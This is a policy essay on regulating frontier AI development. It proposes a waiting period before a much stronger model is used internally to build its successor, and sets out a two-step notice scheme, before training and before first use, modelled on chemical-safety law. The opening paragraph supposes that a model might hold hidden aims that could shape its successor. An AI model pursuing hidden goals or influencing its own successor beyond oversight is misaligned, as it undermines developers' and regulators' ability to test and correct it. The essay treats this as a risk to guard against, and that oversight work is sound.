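In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A rule tied to release would not cover this internal use. The wait would give people time to test the model before its mistakes, or any hidden aims, could affect its successor.

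The cost depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it makes a company's research *s* times as fast. If the company carries on with its old model for *w* days, it does less work in that time but can catch up at the faster pace afterwards:

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

A 90-day wait for a model that speeds up research by 20 percent sets the company's research back 15 days. The setback is 45 days if the model doubles the pace and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. It is therefore small for a model that barely helps and largest for one that could bring on its successor much sooner. That seems roughly right to me as a design, though the calculation leaves out what happens if rivals don't wait.

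A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI joined Anthropic in September in pledging to slow development, and paused training of its most capable models. Companies can abandon a voluntary pledge, so Amodei's wait would be more dependable as a legal duty on every developer near the frontier. The wait would also have to apply to customers who do AI research. Otherwise, competitors could use a developer's newly released model to build their own while the developer's researchers waited.

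The regulator would still have to decide which models are "much stronger". It could compare each model's results with those of the last model it reviewed, and apply the wait only if the difference exceeded a set threshold. Smaller improvements would need only the ordinary notice.

### Two notices

A law could ask for a short notice before training and a full one before use. The idea isn't new. In April 2024 Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King published a framework under which developers would notify an oversight body before a frontier training run and obtain a licence before release. A version that also covered internal use would work like this:

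1. **Before training**, the developer sends a page giving the planned compute, the type of training data, the expected finish date and how it will protect the weights. It can start training at once.
2. **Before the first use outside contained research**, whether by staff or customers, it sends the full notice with its test results and observes a short wait.
3. **When release happens**, it confirms the date and the version, much as a chemical company files a notice of commencement.

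The short notice before training would reveal little about whether a model was dangerous, but it would let an agency book reviewers and request particular tests while the developer could still plan them. The agency could also ask about security before there was a finished model to steal. The EPA similarly invites companies to meet before they file. A required notice would be more reliable, because a developer with something to hide could decline a meeting.

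Developers have good reasons to object to the first notice. The date and size of a training run are valuable secrets, and an official who knows about a run may be tempted to delay it. Legislators could address both objections by keeping the notice confidential and stating in the law that training doesn't need permission. Developers might also have to file notices for runs that fail, but that is only a page per run, whereas TSCA requires companies to prepare a full notice even for chemicals they never make.

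The start of training is harder to define, because a developer may keep improving an old model with reinforcement learning and never start another large pretraining run. The first notice should therefore be due whenever the training planned since the last notice exceeds a set amount of compute, or when the developer expects a large gain in a dangerous skill. Neither test would cover an unexpected improvement that took little compute, so the full notice before use would have to cover it.

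Models may also change between the full notice and the first day of use. Under TSCA, a company must send the EPA any new information that materially changes its notice during the review, within ten days of receiving it and at least five days before the review period ends. If the information arrives in the last five days, the company must contact the EPA immediately. An AI developer could file on a nearly finished model and report later changes under a similar rule. In the example, a 30-day wait would cause no delay if the developer could file on day 80 and its model changed little before day 110. If the final weeks of training made the model much better at hacking, the wait should start again.

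Two-step filing looks like the best compromise on current evidence, but it requires more filings than notice at release, and some of its benefits are uncertain. Developers could settle much of the argument with records they already have. For every frontier model since 2024, they could give a regulator the dates when training ended, when staff first used the model for real work and when customers got it, along with the date of every serious incident. If nearly all the serious incidents came after release, notice at release would be enough. The 2026 disclosures suggest they did not, but those cover only what companies chose to reveal.

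A second study could show how useful a notice before training is. Before each large run, the developer would predict the finished model's scores on tests of a few dangerous skills and file the forecast with the regulator. After training, an independent evaluator would compare the forecast with the results. If the forecasts for 20 or 30 runs were usually close, a worrying forecast could justify stricter security or earlier testing. If they were usually far off, the regulator should use the notice before training only to plan reviews, and the developer's legal duties should depend on tests of the finished model.
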